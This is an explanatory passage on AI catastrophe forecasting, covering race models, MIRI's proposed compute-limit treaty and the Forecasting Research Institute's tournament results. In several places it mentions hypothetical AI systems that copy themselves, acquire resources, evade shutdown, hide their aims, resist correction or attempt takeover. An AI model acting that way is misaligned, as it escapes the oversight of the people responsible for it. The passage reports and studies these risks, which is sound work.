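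Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each company's speed affects the risk. In his example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, so those two figures aren't an independent forecast.

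The more useful part of Gan's analysis is why the companies go so fast. Under the common rule, they would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (a measure of total danger) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would demand 8.3 points, of which

- 0.25 is the ordinary cost of waiting for profits
- 0.5 arises because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates
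- 7.5 comes from the contest to win the market.

Gan fitted the strength of competition to match the assumed speed, so the last figure partly reflects that assumption. But even if the true figure were a third as large, competition would still be the main reason to hurry.

### Whether refusing helps

Opponents of building often hope that one company's refusal would persuade others to slow down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible promise to go slower and spend more on safety leads competitors to slow down too. But Gan finds that when N companies start out even in a race, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth anyway. Otherwise the others keep their pace or speed up. With two companies, the condition is always met. With three, the prize must be worth more than three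 times as much, and with four, more than eight times.

Refusal is therefore more promising in a race between two countries than in one among many companies, though Gan doesn't model countries. He also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

A researcher who resigns has even less direct effect, since the company can usually hire a replacement. But the resignation may change what other people believe. After Coxon left Anthropic, senior colleagues said publicly that they shared his fear. If many people privately want to slow down but each thinks the others don't, such statements could make an agreement possible.

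The opponents' best reply to "others will build it anyway" is that believing this can help make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time for alignment research and make cooperation between the United States and China harder, and that it might lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control for fear of losing to a rival. Each side's preparations would then reinforce the other's belief that no deal was possible.

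### Four responses to a high risk

Amodei and other leaders who expect a substantial risk and build anyway can argue that the benefits justify the risk, or that their company makes a dangerous race somewhat safer. Only the first argument is a reason to want AGI soon, so someone who relies on the second should welcome a slowdown that binds everyone.

Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 request for tools to pace automated AI research, along with his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Mark Chen and Boaz Barak. The signers say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask for a ban or say when anyone should use the tools. Schulman wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and that he wanted companies to start designing it before the government got involved.

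The option to slow down development is useful to people with very different forecasts, which helps to explain why so many employees could sign the statement. A company also gives up little by asking for that option. The statement is good evidence that the signers would like to have it, but weaker evidence that they would agree to use it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its members don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. They want a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries proceed slowly and AI companies disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces.

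The ten-year delay is easy to justify on the group's own figures. In the example that Gan borrows, stricter safety rules cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If ten years achieved no more than that, the share of people now alive who could expect to survive would rise from 25% to

0.925 × 0.6 ≈ 56%.

For someone who starts at 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the delay could save at most five points, but it would lose 7.5 if superintelligence ended all deaths. That person would need another reason to support the plan, such as concern for future generations or doubt about the medical benefits. The loss may also be smaller than 7.5 points. A reader of the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and some of that wealth would presumably go into keeping people alive.

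MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes furthest. It would halt dangerous advances until development can continue without risks such as extinction, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The United States and China would start the agreement, and other countries would join later.

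MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how inspectors would verify an international agreement limiting AI training. Software is easy to hide, but the most advanced chips pass through a few companies, mainly Nvidia, which designs them; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which supplies the manufacturing machines. Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, into monitored facilities. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations, and nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴. About 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ by 2025, over ten times that limit.

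The two limits fit together well. An H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the cap. A small hidden cluster would be of little use to a cheat unless somebody found a much more efficient way to train AI. MIRI would therefore restrict research into better algorithms and chips as well, which is far harder to police than buildings full of hardware. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks.

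Those powers are a serious drawback, and Bostrom worries that strict global enforcement could lead towards totalitarianism or turn a pause into a permanent ban. MIRI answers that countries frightened of superintelligence might attack one another anyway, and that agreed procedures would make this less likely. Its draft also provides for a review every three years and lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice.

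Bostrom and MIRI disagree less about the length of the delay than the surgery analogy suggests. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's table is 15.5 years, even with a death rate that weighs heavily against waiting. MIRI would wait for generations if necessary, which makes sense if safety research is slow or if the interests of future people count. Much of their disagreement about a halt is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be if it were built today and whether governments could enforce a pause without doing more harm than good.

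## Whether debate and track records have narrowed the disagreement

Opponents of building AGI and their more moderate colleagues would argue less about a pause if they agreed on how dangerous superintelligence is. Forecasting researchers have had people with opposing views debate for months, but this barely narrowed the disagreement. They have also checked whose earlier predictions about AI came true. People who expected fast progress did better, but a forecast of extinction also depends on many other assumptions.

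### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers wanted to reward accurate forecasts, and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

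*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times as high. Both groups seem to have thought that roughly a fifth or a quarter of such catastrophes would kill everyone, so they disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all.

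Neither group changed the other's views much. The experts also gave higher risk estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that part of the gap has nothing to do with AI. The two groups' forecasts of near-term AI progress were often fairly close. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2035.

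The organisers later found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried everybody else was. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. A less charitable explanation is that people forecast less carefully when nobody will check the answer for decades.

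Some readers blamed the format. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought AI was hype, and hadn't prepared to argue with them.

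### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and much more time. Eleven were "sceptics" who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were "concerned" participants, whom the institute expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned group. Members of this group didn't have to oppose building AGI, so it only roughly represents the researchers who do.

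Participants argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small change was due in large part to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to "takeover". The project's definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which people survive but hold no power, so a participant's estimate could fall while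 their overall worry stayed the same.

The medians also don't show how much people differed within each group. The sceptics' final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried sceptic ended up much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to most other sceptics.

Ignorance of the arguments explains little of this disagreement. In Field's survey, a five-minute reading changed few minds, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* had weeks, and in a survey at the end most could state the other side's case well. However, a commenter on the report noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned participants' argument that survival requires many things to go right.

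That omission matters because the sceptics' own favourite argument was its mirror image, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Suppose the future depends on four independent matters, each with even odds of going well. Someone who thinks all four must go badly for humanity to die out gets

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

Someone who thinks all four must go well for humanity to survive gets a chance of extinction of

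1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

They agree on the odds of every separate event and still end up almost as far apart as LeCun and Yampolskiy.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change people's minds about 2100. Participants then forecast the most promising ones, estimating how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

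The question that promised to bring the two sides closest was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Take a sceptic and a concerned participant to whom Rosenberg and colleagues gave the names Blake and Yael. They started 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them 30.3 points apart. If evaluators found nothing, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would be 19.2. Combining the two people's odds gives the finding a 22% chance, so the average gap in 2030 would be

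0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The best question in the project would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between Yael and Blake. Even that reduction depends on Blake's doubts about the finding. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and at those odds the average gap would be 22.7 points, the same as at the start. No one should expect to become less worried on average, because anyone who did should be less worried already.

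Other events would have a larger effect if they happened, though participants thought most of them unlikely. The table gives each group's median chance that each event happens by 2030, and its median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does. Sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: event | Sceptics: catastrophe if so | Concerned: event | Concerned: catastrophe if so |
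|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large, growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts picked by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
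| Major powers are at war with each other for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous, which would raise their estimates about tenfold, though only to around 1%. Concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment, including purely theoretical progress. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too, so this isn't necessarily tribal. But one side may then change its mind without persuading the other. Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, has recently raised his near-term estimates.

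In the first row, evidence of dangerous abilities left the concerned group's median at 25%, because some of them would be more worried that dangerous AI had come sooner, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught it in time. Participants split in a similar way over economic growth above 15% a year, which would show both that AI was powerful and that people had kept it under control so far. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither.

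Answers of this kind are also unstable. Concerned participants put the median chance of a catastrophe following two separate events in which AI killed people at 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and at 17% when they spent an hour. They also said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but shortly afterwards some of them lowered their estimates because of policy.

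Events can also meet a definition without settling the disagreement. Another of the project's questions counted autonomous hacking as "power-seeking". The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 arguably qualify, but a sceptic could fairly reply that the models were only doing an assigned exercise and did it badly.

### Disagreements about the next thousand years

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would happen next, including when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

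Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, consisting of extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a steep fall in human wellbeing. These are the medians:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

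The sceptics put the chance of a terrible outcome within a thousand years at about 30%, and the concerned group put it at about 40%. These figures are close partly because they combine very different outcomes. The median estimate for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned group. The sceptics still took small risks seriously, and one of them remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

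Sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought many important tasks would still need people even after AI could do more than 95% of cognitive tasks, much as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would probably take longer to master physical work than mental work. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that people wouldn't deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

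Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to worldviews that extend beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

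Calling this a difference of worldview may go too far. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that, if it were one, the concerned group would have to trust long arguments on other subjects too. If they trust them only about AI, they could be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another commenter replied that anybody who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. Both points are reasonable, and a project about AI alone couldn't show which is right.

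### Who has been right about AI so far

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to this result and AI's actual scores on three tests, and the experts 24.6%.

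This favors the more worried group, but only modestly, since the experts were surprised as well. Across all 38 questions, which included subjects such as renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

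Forecasters who worry more about AI than these experts have a better record of predicting how AI will perform on tests of its ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people whom the AI Digest had recruited mostly through X and its newsletter. Most were fairly junior. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction.

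| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
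| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents predicted test results well but were much less accurate about events outside the tests. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted test results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

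Todd's scoring in October 2026, which covered 18 months, gave similar results. The forecasts of superforecasters and the public lagged furthest behind actual progress, those of AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced fairly accurate forecasts. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

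Bold forecasts were not always right, however. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

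The people with the best record in Todd's review include leaders of companies that are building AGI, so accuracy about capabilities doesn't separate supporters from opponents of building it. Even if the people who expected fast progress were right, that alone is not enough reason to trust them about extinction.

The collaboration's own figures show how little capabilities settle. Suppose we could tell both groups for certain that powerful AI will exist by 2100. If we assume that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the sceptics' final estimate would become

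0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%,

and the concerned group's

20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%.

A correct guess about AI performance on a mathematics test would leave almost the whole disagreement in place, because it does not directly support the other beliefs a forecaster needs to predict that powerful AI will cause extinction. The forecaster must also believe that such systems will have goals that conflict with human survival, that people will fail to control them, and that governments and companies will respond too late or too weakly.

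Society's response to AI has been especially hard to predict. In 2023, concerned participants were pleasantly surprised by how seriously politicians took AI. In 2025, the AI Digest's forecasters expected the public to become about three times as concerned as it did. Both those who think institutions will fail and those who think they will cope can cite recent surprises.

The speed of AI progress matters to anyone who is optimistic because they expect it to be slow. The sceptics put the chance of bad outcomes at about 30% over a thousand years, but placed most of it after 2100. If AI reached in 30 years the stage they expected in 2450, some of that probability should move into this century, and people would have less time to prepare. The superforecasters' errors therefore give such sceptics good reason to raise their estimates.

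### What anyone can test beforehand

Researchers can partly test the premises about goals and control. They can look for models that hide their aims, resist correction or behave worse when they detect no monitoring, and can check whether training that works on today's models still works on the next ones. Barak's expectation that smaller failures will come first can also be tested, since a serious takeover attempt with no earlier signs would be strong evidence against it.

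Some opponents' arguments are harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence until it has a real chance to win, and Yampolskiy expects control to fail eventually, so a few years of well-behaved AI are compatible with both views. Good behaviour should still count for something. The concerned participants said they would lower their estimates from 25% to about 23% if evaluators hadn't found the dangerous combination of abilities by the end of 2030.

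A single percentage may be the wrong way to state the risk when so much is untested. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6, and revealing one of the hidden sides would narrow that range. Two people who put the chance of extinction at 5% and 40% might accept the same wide range and only be reporting different ends of it.

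AI may eventually help with these forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He considers it an open problem how well they will do on unusual questions, including conditional ones like those the collaboration relied on. For forecasts of human extinction, they will also have no past cases to learn from.

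### A forecast nobody can see come true

If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to record that the forecast was right. And if humanity survives, that will say surprisingly little about who judged the risk better. Imagine somebody who now finds the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally believable. Survival to 2100 is 80% likely on the concerned group's view and 99.88% likely on the sceptics'. If people do survive, the probability that the sceptics were right rises from 50% only to

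0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.8) ≈ 56%.

Some would say that confidence in safety shouldn't rise at all, since nobody could have observed the alternative. Either way, more than seventy years of safety would do little to settle the question.

The same problem undermines the usual rewards for accuracy. Extinction forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and in that case a forecaster who gave extinction no chance gets a perfect score. The tournament's organisers partly got round this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts, but those forecasts may all be wrong. Nobody yet knows whether people who are accurate over a year or two are also accurate over decades. Big Think quotes an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years to begin to find out.

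Forecasts of takeover or disempowerment are easier to check, as long as some people survive and can still compare notes. Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year is one such forecast. A quiet year would hardly count against it, since he thought that was 90% likely. If he gave the same figure every year for twenty years and no takeover happened, the chance of such a run, had he been right each time, would be

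0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%,

which would be a fairly good reason to think he had been too worried.
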